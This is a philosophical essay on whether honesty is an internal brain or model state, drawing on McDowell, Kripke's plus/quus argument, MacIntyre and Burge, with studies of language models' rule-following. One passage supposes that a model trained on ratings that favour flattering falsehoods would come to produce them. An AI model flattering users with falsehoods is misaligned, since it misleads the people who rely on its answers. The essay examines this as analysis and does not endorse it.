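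The self-model is the strongest candidate for being necessary, at least in a modest form. To lie, an agent has to make an assertion of its own. A model that writes a swindler's lines in a play isn't lying, so an honest model has to distinguish its own assertions from those it writes for a character. The emotion vectors don't capture this difference, because they respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as the assistant's. Sun and Zhang did find that Qwen's direction for its own altruism is partly distinct from its direction for the altruism it expects from others.

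The values tied to the self-model also have to last. Zare argues that a persona is a "controllable parameter" and not a commitment, because researchers can steer it and because models' expressed values become less stable in long conversations. But people can be steered too. A weak electric current through the scalp can make them cheat less at dice, and this doesn't show that they have no commitments. The instability is better evidence, since it arises without anyone steering the model.

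Zare proposes another test that could separate a stable disposition from temporary compliance. Researchers would push a model's activations away from their usual state for some time, then stop and see whether the model returned to its earlier conduct in new situations that did not repeat its original instructions. They would need to compare it with a second model that behaved identically in ordinary tests but only because of a prompt. If both recovered equally well, the test would have failed to tell them apart. A model with a stable disposition to lie might recover too, so the researchers would also have to judge whether the conduct it returned to was honest.

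No direction found so far comes close to passing all these tests for honesty. If a model has an honest disposition, it is probably in the weights that determine how the model responds in desperate situations or when a lie would please the user, rather than in a single direction that researchers can add or subtract.

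## Checking whether an internal state can settle what counts as acting well

Suppose researchers found a pattern in the brain, or in a model's weights, that was present in every honest agent they tested and absent from every dishonest one. To find it, they would first have had to sort agents and acts into honest and dishonest. Two arguments suggest that nothing about the pattern itself could have determined which were honest. John McDowell, a philosopher who defends an Aristotelian view of ethics, developed one in papers from 1979 and 1981. Saul Kripke published the other in a 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. If either argument works, internal states fail the correctness test.

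### Virtue without a formula

*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) treats a virtue as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. A kind person, for example, notices that a situation calls for a certain act and does it for that reason. They may not have the word "kind", and may think of the act only as the thing to do. Kindness also takes more than gentleness, because a kind person can tell when one person's right to an act matters more than the upset it will cause another.

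McDowell doubts that anyone could write down what such a person knows. However subtle the rules, applying them mechanically would in some cases seem wrong even to the person who wrote them. Aristotle had already said that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests that Aristotle might reasonably count as the forefather of particularism, a family of views united by doubt about whether moral judgement rests on general principles.

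Simple rules of honesty fail in this way. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, retell a case from Plato's *Republic* in which a man has borrowed a knife from a friend, who returns in a frenzy and demands it back so that he can kill someone. The rule "Tell the truth and return what you borrow" gives the wrong answer here. We could add an exception for owners who plan a murder, but it would not cover owners who plan to hurt themselves, and we might wrongly apply it to owners who talk about killing but don't mean it.

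In his 1981 paper, *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*, McDowell applied the point to "thick" concepts such as cruelty and honesty, which both describe and evaluate an act. His opponents were non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgements express attitudes and do not state facts. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* explains that non-cognitivists hold that a thick concept splits into a description and an evaluation, so someone could learn which acts the concept covers without the evaluation. McDowell argued that this is not always possible.

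Applied to honesty and internal states, the argument goes like this:

1. An honest agent can usually tell what honesty calls for, even in new kinds of situation.
2. The acts that honesty calls for share no pattern that anyone could state without moral terms.
3. So someone with no grasp of the moral outlook could not extend the list of honest acts to new cases.
4. A description of an agent's internal state in neural or computational terms contains no moral terms.
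5. So no such description settles which acts are honest.

Steps 4 and 5 apply McDowell's argument to reduction, though he was not writing about brain scans or AI. Most of the dispute is about premise 2, that honest acts share no non-moral pattern. Philosophers call this claim "shapelessness".

### Whether there has to be a pattern

Children learn what lying is from a limited number of examples, and then recognise kinds of lies they have never met. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued that ethical cases have to share a pattern that can be described in non-moral words, because a learner can go from a finite set of examples to new ones only by picking up something the examples have in common. Jackson concedes elsewhere that there might be no such pattern.

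They also point out that moral judgements closely follow non-moral descriptions, and change as we learn new facts. We hear that someone broke a promise, and think that it was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and change our minds. If we later learn that many more people died as a result, we go back to our original judgement.

A defender of shapelessness can reply that the examples do have something in common, since they are all lies or all acts of cheating, but that only someone with a moral outlook can see it. In McDowell's description of this kind of learning, a teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few cases and talks a little about why, and the pupil can then handle new cases alone. McDowell prefers to explain this by saying that, among creatures who share a human nature and a way of life, such teaching can sharpen a learner's sense of which situations are alike. The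 pupil's success is harder to explain if we suppose that the pupil has extracted a universal formula, because the pupil would have had to guess a formula that the teacher cannot state either.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith could accept much of this. The pupil is a physical creature who responds to words, faces and coins. If the pupil's responses depend on these, there is some mapping from non-moral facts to responses. The mapping can't be an endless list, because it fits inside a finite brain. But it describes how the pupil responds, and pupils make mistakes, so it may not match which acts are right. Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that moral words apply to acts because of what the acts are like in other respects. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends shapelessness against this related argument and concludes that the view is still viable.

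Shapelessness might also be true but have little to do with morality. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen argues that general factors explain it, with no special role for evaluation. For example, physicists could not list what beanbags, thrones and deckchairs have in common without mentioning sitting, but nobody concludes that chairs are anything more than matter. If honesty is shapeless only in this way, the problem is the one Fodor raised about money, and the same replies apply.

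Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that people who defend a stronger kind of shapelessness, on which thick concepts are irreducible, must accept a radical holism, on which what a consideration counts for depends on the rest of the situation. This seems right for some considerations. The truth of a statement usually counts in favour of making it, but a seller who chooses a true statement because it will mislead the buyer gets no credit for its truth.

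### What trained networks add

Networks like the ones in Churchland's theory learn to sort cases without anyone writing down a formula. If a network with seven billion weights sorted descriptions of acts into honest and dishonest about as well as thoughtful people do, its weights and the program that uses them would together specify a pattern in purely numerical terms. No human could understand that specification, and there might be no shorter one.

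Premise 2 conflates two claims. A good enough network would be a counterexample to the claim that no statement of the pattern exists at all, but it would not refute the weaker claim that nobody could state the pattern in a form that people can understand and use. It would also cast doubt on the claim that outsiders could not extend the list (step 3), since someone with no interest in morality could type in a new case and read the answer.

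McDowell's defenders might reply that the network is not really an outsider. It learned from examples that people had labelled, or from text by people who already cared about honesty, so its moral outlook is borrowed from them. This is a fair point about where the pattern came from, but children also learn honesty from people who already have it, and we don't usually call their honesty borrowed once they grow up.

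A better reply is that the network will make mistakes, and nothing in its weights marks them as mistakes. Suppose it classifies selling a house with a leaking roof as honest whenever the buyer doesn't ask about the roof. This may be an error, or it may be correct. Tracing the computation would show how the network reached this classification, but we would have to think about what sellers owe buyers to decide whether it is right. The printout would therefore show what the network classifies as honest, which may differ from what is honest. A complete map of a person's brain would have the same limitation.

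### Practical wisdom

Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, argue that machine learning could not produce full virtue even with a very good training set. They distinguish good character, meaning reliable habits of feeling and response, from practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the capacity to see what to do in a particular situation. Following Hursthouse, they think nice teenagers have good habits but not yet wisdom. They grant for the sake of argument that an AI system could become as good as a nice teenager, because habits are regular and regular responses can be learned from examples.

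Their example of such a system is Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained in 2022 to follow a list of rules, including rules against lying. Sparrow was also supposed to avoid conspiracy theories, but it had no definition of one and only avoided answers that resembled those people had judged to be conspiracy theories. Groff and Symons add that it could not decide between its rules when they conflicted.

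A wise adult can settle such conflicts. In one of Groff and Symons's cases, a man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, then gets a chance to hear a band he has wanted to see all his life, but he would have to stay away overnight. A teenager might insist that he must keep the promise because he made it, while an adult might judge that this one is worth breaking. Designers could try to train a model to rank promises against other values, but the right ranking changes from case to case. The model would therefore seem to need further training on which ranking to use when, and that training would raise the same question. Groff and Symons conclude that practical wisdom is neither rule-following nor generalisation from examples. The only rule that always works is to do what a wise person would do, which doesn't help someone who isn't wise.

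Part of this is out of date. Current language models routinely discuss conflicts like the one about the geraniums and give reasons for keeping or breaking the promise, though how well they weigh those reasons is a separate question. People also face the regress. An adult who puts the concert first presumably doesn't consult a ranking of rankings. If a person can stop the regress by judging the particular case, we need a reason to think a network couldn't.

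Groff and Symons give a metaphysical reason. They hold that practical wisdom is a power that does not consist in regular sequences of any kind, deterministic or probabilistic, whereas trained systems work by such sequences. They accept that this view conflicts with any metaphysics built out of regular sequences. It also seems to conflict with the usual assumption in neuroscience that brains work in regular ways. If that assumption is correct and some people are wise, regularity does not prevent wisdom, so their argument does not rule out wisdom in machines. If they are right about practical wisdom, it is not a brain state as neuroscientists understand brain states.

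### Plus and quus

Kripke's argument does not depend on shapelessness. It begins with addition, for which everyone can state the rule. Suppose that Anna has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

> x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
>
> x quus y = 5, otherwise

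All of Anna's past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism About Rules* (2011) explains that if she meant quus, she ought to answer 5 when asked for 68 plus 57, in order to keep using "plus" as she did before. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125, but asks what makes it true that Anna meant addition.

She can't reply that she told herself in advance what to say about 68 and 57, because she had never thought about them. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, quotes Kripke's remark that he had given himself "only a finite number of examples" of the function. Any finite list of examples fits many rules. Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026), in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, give the series 2, 4, 8. The next number is 16 if the rule is to double, and 10 if it is to add 2 and 4 in turn. It is 7004 if the rule is

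> f(n) = 1165n³ − 6989n² + 12814n − 6988

which does give 2, 4 and 8 when n is 1, 2 and 3.

Anna might say that she had an instruction in mind, such as to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic can then ask what she meant by "count". McDowell (1984) summarises the problem in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* by saying that anything in her mind would require the answer 125 only if it is interpreted in a particular way. If she says she also had the right interpretation in mind, the sceptic can reinterpret that.

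According to Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, the problem applies to every linguistic expression, and so it applies to "honest". Anna keeps a shop, and until now she has always dealt with customers and suppliers in person. She gives correct change and speaks up when someone undercharges her. We can define a rival to honesty, "quonesty", that fits everything she has done:

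When the other party is a person, an act is quonest if and only if it is honest; when the other party is a machine, an act is quonest if and only if it makes the agent as much money as possible.

A supplier's automatic payment system refunds Anna $400 when the supplier owes her $40. The honest thing is to report the mistake, and the quonest thing is to keep the money. What made it true, before the refund arrived, that her standard was honesty and not quonesty? Quonesty is less far-fetched than quus, since some people who would never shortchange a neighbour will happily keep the extra money from a faulty cash machine, and they may not think they have broken any of their own rules.

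Kripke's argument, adapted to this case, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If Anna's standard is honesty and not quonesty, some fact makes this so.
2. Her past acts do not make it so, because they fit both standards.
3. No instruction or image in her mind makes it so, because she could interpret it to fit either standard.
4. Her dispositions do not make it so, because they settle what she will do with the refund and not what she should do.
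5. So no fact about Anna, taken by herself, makes her standard honesty.

### Why a disposition seems to fall short

The natural reply is that Anna already had a disposition to report mistakes like this one, whether or not she had ever acted on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* lists finitude, systematic errors and normativity as problems for this kind of reply.

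Anna's dispositions are finite, which is a problem because addition covers numbers too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. She has no disposition to answer questions about those numbers. Likewise, she has no disposition to deal fairly in a transaction too complicated for her to follow.

Errors are a harder problem for the simplest dispositional view. According to this view, what a person means by "plus" is whatever function matches his dispositions. Suppose a man always forgets to carry. To add 68 and 57, he adds 8 and 7, writes down the 5, adds 6 and 5, and answers 115. If the view is right, he means a function for which 115 is the correct answer, so he has not made a mistake. The view therefore implies that nobody could make a systematic mistake.

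Honesty raises the same difficulty. Ben always reports it when a person overpays him. When a machine overpays him, he reports it unless he is worried about money. We could say that he is honest but weak. We could also say that he fully meets a different standard, which makes an exception for machines when he is worried about money. A complete list of what Ben would do in every possible situation fits both descriptions. We can call his failures to report lapses only by using a standard that the list doesn't contain.

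This leads to the problem of normativity, which McDowell expresses by saying that the exercises of a disposition cannot be faithful to it. A fragile glass that survives a fall has done nothing wrong, but when Ben keeps the money, he falls short of honesty and possibly of a standard he accepts himself.

### Ideal conditions, functions and natural properties

One way to allow for errors is to consider only what people would do in ideal conditions. A man who forgets to carry when adding 68 and 57 would answer 125 if he had enough time, attention and memory. Kripke objected that we have no idea what people would do with much larger brains, and that they might go mad. Fodor replied that scientists often use such idealisations. Physicists accept the ideal gas law without knowing everything that would happen if molecules took up no space.

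Fodor's reply works better for addition than for honesty. With more time and attention, a con artist would probably get better at deceiving people. If ideal conditions also include freedom from temptation, nearly everyone counts as honest, even though resisting temptation is a large part of what we want honest people to do. Defining ideal conditions as those in which people see what they owe to others assumes the standard that the reply was supposed to supply.

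Ruth Millikan proposed in 1990 that biological functions supply the standard. A heart that has stopped is still supposed to pump, because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping. Her best-known example is the male hoverfly, which intercepts a female by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye. We can invent a quus-like rule that differs from the fly's usual rule only at speeds its ancestors never encountered. Millikan answers that the ancestors caught females because they conformed to the usual rule, so that is the rule the fly's nervous system is supposed to follow. A fly that turns the wrong way has made a mistake, whatever its dispositions are.

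This is a good account of how a creature can make mistakes, but it may give the wrong standard for honesty. If human honesty evolved because cheats got caught, its function might allow cheating whenever nobody could find out. Training is the closest thing a language model has to natural selection. If the people who rate a model's answers sometimes prefer a flattering falsehood, producing such falsehoods is part of what the model's internal states are for. Functions also depend on history. On Millikan's view, a copy of Anna that formed by chance a minute ago would have no functions, even though its brain would be exactly like hers. So anyone who answers Kripke this way gives up the claim that Anna's internal state alone settles the matter.

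Lewis suggested in 1983 that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that things that share them really resemble one another. If two functions fit Anna's use of "plus" equally well, she means the more natural one, so she means addition rather than quus, which has an arbitrary break at 57. The naturalness of addition is not a fact about Anna, but it is the same for everyone, so two people with identical brains would still mean the same thing, at least as far as naturalness is concerned. This reply is the most favourable of the three to the view that honesty is an internal state.

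It is not obvious that honesty is more natural than quonesty. The difference between people and machines is real and probably sharper than some of the distinctions that honesty requires, such as the one between misleading a buyer and bluffing at poker. If McDowell is right that honest acts look like a jumble to anyone who describes them without moral terms, then Lewis's principle might favour some simpler rival to honesty. For the reply to work, honest acts must share something like the pattern that Jackson, Pettit and Smith believe in, and that pattern must be fairly simple.

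### Whether a community does any better

In a solution he attributes to Wittgenstein, Kripke stops looking for a fact about Anna and looks instead at when people say that someone means addition. They say it when her answers agree with theirs often enough for them to rely on her, and they correct her when she goes wrong. On this view, someone who has never belonged to a community means nothing by her words when we consider her in isolation. Anna's standard would count as honesty because other people treat her as sharing their standard and would object if she kept the refund.

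Simon Blackburn objected in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984) that the sceptic can ask the same question about the community. Its members have added only finitely many numbers between them, and their shared dispositions include shared mistakes. Blackburn compared the members of a community to the successive stages of one person's life. If agreement between Anna on Monday and Anna on Tuesday doesn't settle what she means, it is hard to see why agreement between Anna and Ben should. If everyone in a town kept mistaken refunds from machines, and the town's agreement set the standard of honesty, the townspeople could not all be wrong, and a visitor who told them they were cheating their suppliers would be mistaken by definition.

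McDowell makes a similar complaint about Crispin Wright, another interpreter of Wittgenstein, who held that a community has no authority above it and so no standard to meet. McDowell points out that an order to bring a yellow flower differs from an order to bring a flower that everyone will approve of. Likewise, Anna's duty is to return the supplier's money, even if her neighbours would approve of her keeping it.

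McDowell thinks that Kripke misread Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein describes a paradox, on which any act can fit any rule under some interpretation, but he then says that it rests on the mistaken assumption that we always grasp a rule by interpreting it. People who have learned to use signposts just go the way the sign points. This is more than a reflex, because there is a custom of using signposts, and someone who walks the other way has misread the sign. On his reading, premise 3 of Kripke's argument is false, because Anna does not have to interpret whatever she has in mind. She can just see that the extra $360 is not hers and report it.

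This is less helpful to someone who wants to reduce honesty to a brain state. McDowell thinks no description of a brain, or of a whole town, can capture what following a rule is if it leaves out right and wrong. In his 1979 paper, he accepted that knowing a person's physiology might give us good scientific grounds for predicting what they will do next. But he imagined someone who keeps adding 2 correctly, from 1000 to 1002 and 1004, while feeling that mere habit has taken over and the steps no longer make sense. The prediction would come true even though the person no longer understood what they were doing. A reductionist can answer that this feeling presumably has a neural basis too, and that a complete prediction would have included it.

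McDowell's reading also seems to leave out the explanation a reductionist wants. He admits that the appeal to custom is only a programme for a solution until someone explains how a custom makes following a sign different from merely reacting to it. But his objection to Kripke and Wright is strong, because if no standard exists at the level of the community, correcting individuals who depart from common practice cannot create one.

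### Rules in language models

A language model is in much the same position as Kripke's Anna, since it has learned from a large but finite number of examples and then meets new cases. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, argue that success on any fixed test therefore cannot show that a model has acquired a rule. They gave ten models arithmetic problems that separate finding a rule from applying it. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model first had to express the solution as a formula:

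> f(a, b, c, d) = (a − b − c) × d

It then had to use its own formula on a problem with the same structure, about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is (347 − 89 − 53) × 17, or $3,485.

When two versions of the model Qwen3 solved the second problem of each pair directly, the larger got 91.6% correct and the smaller 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, the larger got 86.9% and the smaller 72.0%. The larger version wrote 191 correct formulas for the 214 problems and applied 181 of them correctly to ordinary numbers, but only 90 to the most extreme numbers in the study.

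In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave the models an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to record every step. The larger Qwen3 got 90 out of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers, but only 39% with 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of the 90 correct sums came with a correct record of the steps. A model can give the right answer without following the procedure it was given, much as a shopkeeper can give the right change for the wrong reason.

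These results describe the models' dispositions, which depart from addition when the numbers get long. Kripke's argument would apply just as well to a model that never made a mistake. As with Ben, we can still ask whether the models have a faulty grasp of addition or a good grasp of something else. Barman and colleagues think that a model that had learned the rule would get gradually worse with longer numbers, whereas the models they trained on shorter sums failed abruptly just beyond the lengths they had seen. This is reasonable evidence that those models had not learned the rule, but we can read it that way only because we already know which function we are looking for. We also can't conclude much about AI systems in general from these results because, as Barman and colleagues acknowledge, tools and other kinds of training may extend a model's range.

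Their comparison between a test and a community is more useful for thinking about honesty. Other people keep correcting a speaker, while a test checks a model only against a fixed record of past judgements. If a test of honesty contained only dealings between people, a quonest model would get full marks. Barman and colleagues also observe that a practice can settle which answer is correct without explaining what enables anyone to give it. So even if a community sets the standard for honesty, an internal state still has a role in explaining how anyone meets it.

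Some years earlier, Badea and Artus had drawn the practical conclusion from Wittgenstein that any rule designers give a machine can be interpreted in ways that fit its wording but defeat its purpose. They compare this to the "flying wedge" in American football, in which a whole team linked arms and charged down the field in front of the ball carrier. It broke no rule, but it was dangerous and dull, and the authorities banned it to protect values, such as skill and flair, that were not in the rules. Among other remedies, Badea and Artus suggest showing machines how to behave instead of telling them. Examples may well work better than rules in practice, but they don't remove the problem, because it also arose with Anna, who had only examples.

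Fenoglio (2026) draws a broader conclusion in *Asymmetric Communication*. Fenoglio argues that because no fact about an isolated system determines what counts as correct, the standards for a model's answers lie entirely with people, who judge the answers and are accountable for their consequences. In Fenoglio's view, better performance or an ability to monitor its own states would not change this, because the model would still lack a position among people who can challenge it, penalise it and withdraw their trust.

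If this argument is sound, it also applies to an isolated human being. People would then differ from models by belonging to a community, not by having a special kind of internal state. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could make AI systems members of a community too. The argument therefore doesn't support the view that honesty is a brain state in people and that models can't be honest because they have no brains.

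### Standards among agents that start without a language

Language models learn human standards from human text, so studying them can't show whether standards of use could arise without it. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained agents that started with no language. Two agents shared a vocabulary of seven meaningless signals and had ten steps to complete a joint task. Each agent could observe only its own state but needed information about the other's, so they had to learn to communicate. Each agent also received an echo of the signal that had gone out, and learned to detect when the echo did not match the signal it had chosen.

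Wu and Xiao designed the experiment to study how agents come to refer to themselves, as a first step in research on consciousness, but it is also relevant to standards of use. A signal in the experiment can be wrong, at least in the sense that it leads the other agent to misjudge the sender's state and so makes the task harder. Earlier research supports the same point. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) describes "naming games" in which populations of artificial agents settle on a shared vocabulary without central control.

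But success in a task is weak evidence of a shared standard. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) notes that most studies of this kind do not check whether agents that coordinate also interpret their signals in the same way. Two agents could succeed in every round so far, one using a plus-like code and the other a quus-like one, and then fail in the first round where the codes differ. Researchers also chose the task and the reward, so the measure of success came from outside the agents. Even perfect coordination would not show whether the agents follow a rule or merely behave in accordance with one. The distinction is similar to that between an honest shopkeeper and one who gives correct change only to attract customers.

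A thermometer can be right or wrong about the temperature, although nothing inside it determines what the temperature is. Honesty may be similar. Anna may have a brain state that leads her to report the refund and to get most other cases right, even if that state is not what makes reporting honest. Internal states would then fail the correctness test, but someone who identifies honesty with an internal state could accept this if the standard is the same for everyone, because any two people with Anna's internal state would both be honest. If what counts as cheating a supplier depends instead on what shopkeepers and suppliers in a particular place expect of each other, two people with the same internal state could differ in whether they are honest.

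## Checking whether the disposition depends on shared social practice

A shopkeeper learns what she owes a supplier from other people, and a different town might have taught her differently. Defenders of the practice view hold that being honest consists partly in taking part in such shared practices, so a person could in principle gain or lose honesty while her brain stayed the same. If they are right, honesty fails the surroundings test.

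### MacIntyre's account of virtue

The view owes most to the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an excerpt from his book *After Virtue*, starts from moralists' wide disagreement about which qualities are virtues. Homer admired physical strength. The New Testament praises humility, which Aristotle seems to have counted as a vice, and Benjamin Franklin's list includes cleanliness and silence. MacIntyre thinks a common idea lies behind these lists, and he begins his account of it with practices.

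People achieve the goods of a practice by trying to meet its standards of excellence. As they do so, their abilities and their understanding of what the activity is for grow. Chess, farming, architecture and physics are practices, but tic-tac-toe, planting turnips and bricklaying are not.

MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who would much rather have candy. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week, and the same again for winning. As long as candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. With luck, the child will come to value what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of strategic imagination, and will then have nothing to gain by cheating. Candy is an external good, because there are other ways to get it. Money and fame are external goods too, and the more of them one person has,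 the less there usually is for others. The internal goods of chess come only from playing chess or games like it. Only people with experience of playing can recognise them, and a player who achieves them enriches the game for everyone.

MacIntyre then provisionally defines a virtue as an acquired quality that people need to achieve the goods internal to practices. Honesty qualifies because people can't get better at a practice without listening to criticism and answering it truthfully. Lies also change the relationships between people in a practice. In one of his examples, a man finds out how a friend died, tells the truth about it to a second friend and lies to a third. Even if he lied out of kindness, he can no longer claim to have the same friendship with both.

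Codes of truthfulness vary. MacIntyre reports that Lutheran pietists taught their children to tell everyone the truth at all times, while traditional Bantu parents taught theirs not to tell it to strangers, who might use it for witchcraft against the family. Many of us learned to lie to great-aunts about their new hats. He thinks truthfulness counts as a virtue under each of these codes. To show convincingly that one neural tendency, to lie to strangers and be truthful with neighbours, would make a person honest in one place and dishonest in another, an argument would need two people who also have the same beliefs. A child who lies to strangers because she fears witchcraft and a child who knows that she is breaking her parents' rule have different beliefs, and presumably different brains.

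The definition alone doesn't show that honesty is partly social. A defender of the practice view has to argue that practices determine whether a person *has* the quality, and not only whether the quality is a virtue. Ascorbic acid is the same molecule in humans and dogs, but it is a vitamin for humans, who have to get it from food, and not for dogs, whose bodies make it. Honesty could likewise be a brain state that counts as a virtue because of what it lets people achieve together.

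### The dispute with Churchland

Paul Churchland, who thinks that character lies in the weights of synapses, considered himself an ally of MacIntyre in 1998, since both follow Aristotle in thinking that people acquire virtues slowly by living with others. But he objected to MacIntyre's account of history. As Churchland reads him, MacIntyre believes that shared practices tightly bound European communities before the Enlightenment, and that modern people have to learn the virtues in something close to a social vacuum.

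Churchland replied by comparing morality with science. For about two thousand years, Aristotelian science also sustained a close-knit set of practices. Physicians worked with the four humours, astronomers cast horoscopes, and alchemists handled metalwork, dyes and medicines. Those practices have given way to dozens of separate sciences whose members can barely follow one another's work, yet hardly anyone thinks science was healthier before. Churchland regards the moral diversity of modern societies in the same way, as a drawback that comes with maturing. He compares MacIntyre to someone who values a settled tradition such as Ptolemy's astronomy above the institutions that allow people to criticise and replace it.

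This is a good argument against nostalgia, but MacIntyre is less conservative than it suggests. He says that beginners have to accept a practice's standards to learn anything, but also that those standards are open to criticism and a practice's goals can change. Even if Churchland is right about history, the practice view could still be true, because whether medieval guilds were better than modern professions doesn't settle whether honesty consists partly in belonging to a group like these.

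Churchland's reply also depends on shared institutions. He says legislatures and courts build up experience over centuries and reach a moral understanding that nobody could achieve alone in one lifetime. He would presumably add that this understanding affects conduct only by changing the synapses of particular people. But a judge who looks up a precedent relies on something that was in a law library and not in her head.

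Also in 1998, the journal *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* printed MacIntyre's *What can moral philosophers learn from the study of the brain?* directly after Churchland's *Précis of the engine of reason, the seat of the soul*, a summary of his book. MacIntyre's doubts about reduction were much older. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, his 1951 master's thesis criticised Freud for seeming to turn moral explanations of people's actions into explanations of what caused their state of mind. He later admitted that successful predictions of behaviour made determinism hard to dismiss, though he could not see how anyone would verify or falsify it.

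The chess example suggests one limit on what brain research could teach a moral philosopher. The research might explain how the child learned to play and what changed when the cheating stopped. But if only players can recognise the goods of chess, a neuroscientist who had never played would not know what the child had come to value. That limits who can interpret the child's brain state, but it doesn't show that the child's new attitude exists outside the brain.

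### Two people with the same brain

The strongest argument for the practice view uses two people whose brains are exactly alike. Clara lives in a society where people make promises. On Monday she tells a friend "I promise to help on Friday", and on Friday she helps, although by then she would rather not. Delia is her exact double, but her society has never had a practice of promising. People there use the same words to announce their current plans, and nobody holds them to those plans. By an enormous coincidence, Delia has only met people who stuck to their plans, and she has seen and heard the same things as Clara. Delia also says the words on Monday and helps on Friday. Is she a promise-keeper?

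The argument that she isn't goes like this:

1. Clara and Delia have the same internal states.
2. Nobody can make a promise where there is no practice of promising.
3. So Clara has made and kept promises, and Delia has not.
4. So being a promise-keeper is not just an internal state.
5. Keeping promises is part of being honest, so honesty is not just an internal state either.

Premise 2 has a long history. Pomona College's course notes *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) explain that Hume thought what we owe one another in such matters depends on human conventions. According to Scanlon's *Promising* (1998), many philosophers have followed Hume in explaining the duty to keep a promise as a duty to follow the rules of a useful or fair practice. Others think that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person who was counting on it, whether or not there is a practice.

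T. M. Scanlon supports the second view with an example of two strangers from different societies on opposite banks of a river. As Liberman (2020) retells it, each stranger's hunting weapon has landed on the other's side, and they promise each other an exchange even though they share no convention. If they can make promises, perhaps Delia can too.

Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace object that an explanation like Scanlon's is circular. The stranger across the river can count on me to return her weapon only if she thinks I have a reason to return it. If my only reason is that she is counting on me, I have no reason until she does, and she has no basis for doing so. A practice would break the circle by giving me a reason we both already know about. The strangers may also have brought the idea of a binding agreement from home, which Delia's neighbours could not have done. The river case shows that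 two people can promise without sharing a convention, but it is weaker evidence that people who had never had a convention could promise.

The step from 3 to 4 is more doubtful, because it moves from what Delia has done to what she is disposed to do. A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. Similarly, if Delia moved to Clara's town tomorrow, she would keep her promises from the first day. One could reply, then, that she already has the disposition and has only lacked occasions to show it.

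### Words that other people define

A case adapted from the philosopher Tyler Burge avoids both objections. In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), Burge describes a man who has had arthritis for years and comes to believe it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge asks us to imagine the same man, with the same physical history, in a community that also uses "arthritis" for certain pains in the thigh. There the man's belief is true, since "arthritis" means something else. Burge concludes that what a person thinks depends partly on how other people use words. He gives a similar example about contracts, which many people wrongly believe have to be in writing.

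Suppose now that both societies have promising, and that Clara and Delia both believe that a promise made over the phone doesn't bind anyone. Clara is mistaken about the custom in her society, but Delia is right about hers. Each tells a friend by phone that she promises to help him move house on Saturday, and then stays at home. Clara's friend was counting on her, while Delia's friend never expected her to come. Clara has broken a promise and Delia hasn't, and they will keep differing in this way as long as they both use the phone this way. So two people with the same internal state can differ in how reliably they keep their promises, even if Scanlon is right that the wrong lies in disappointing someone.

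It is less clear that they differ in honesty. Clara is misinformed. If her friend explained the custom, she would be embarrassed and would stop, and so would Delia if she moved to Clara's society. They share a readiness to find out what they have committed themselves to and to do it. This readiness is a better candidate for honesty than a good record of keeping promises, because we don't usually call someone dishonest for an innocent misunderstanding.

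A follower of Burge could answer that Clara and Delia do not share this core, because it consists partly of thoughts about promises, and their thoughts are about slightly different things. That may be correct, but the same is true of beliefs about arthritis, and nobody concludes that worrying about arthritis means taking part in a social practice, at least not in a sense that would pose a problem for neuroscience. If honesty depends on other people only in this way, it is no more social than most of what we think about.

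### The key and the lock

Burge's argument is about thoughts, but Jennifer McKitrick made a related point about dispositions in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003), against philosophers such as Lewis who hold that dispositions are intrinsic. A key that can open a certain door loses that power if a locksmith changes the lock, even though the key itself has not changed. McKitrick calls dispositions like this extrinsic. Being a brother is also extrinsic, since a man stops being one if his only sibling ceases to exist, even if he himself does not change.

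The obvious reply is that the key still has the intrinsic power to open locks of a certain shape, and only the door's lock has changed. That is true, and it is also true that the key no longer opens this door. A locksmith copying the key cares about its shape, while someone locked out cares about whether it opens the door.

We can redescribe any extrinsic disposition this way by moving the surroundings into the triggering condition. For example, we can say that Delia is disposed to keep promises *if she is somewhere that has them*. Because this always works, the fact that it works for honesty tells us little. We need to know which of the two descriptions people have in mind when they call someone honest. When we recommend a bookkeeper to a friend in another country, we expect her to be honest there too, even if she has to learn a new tax code. Honesty in this sense is like the shape of the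 key. Being trustworthy in a particular trade is more like the key's power to open a particular door, because it requires up-to-date knowledge of what people in the trade expect, and a person can lose it by doing nothing while the trade changes.

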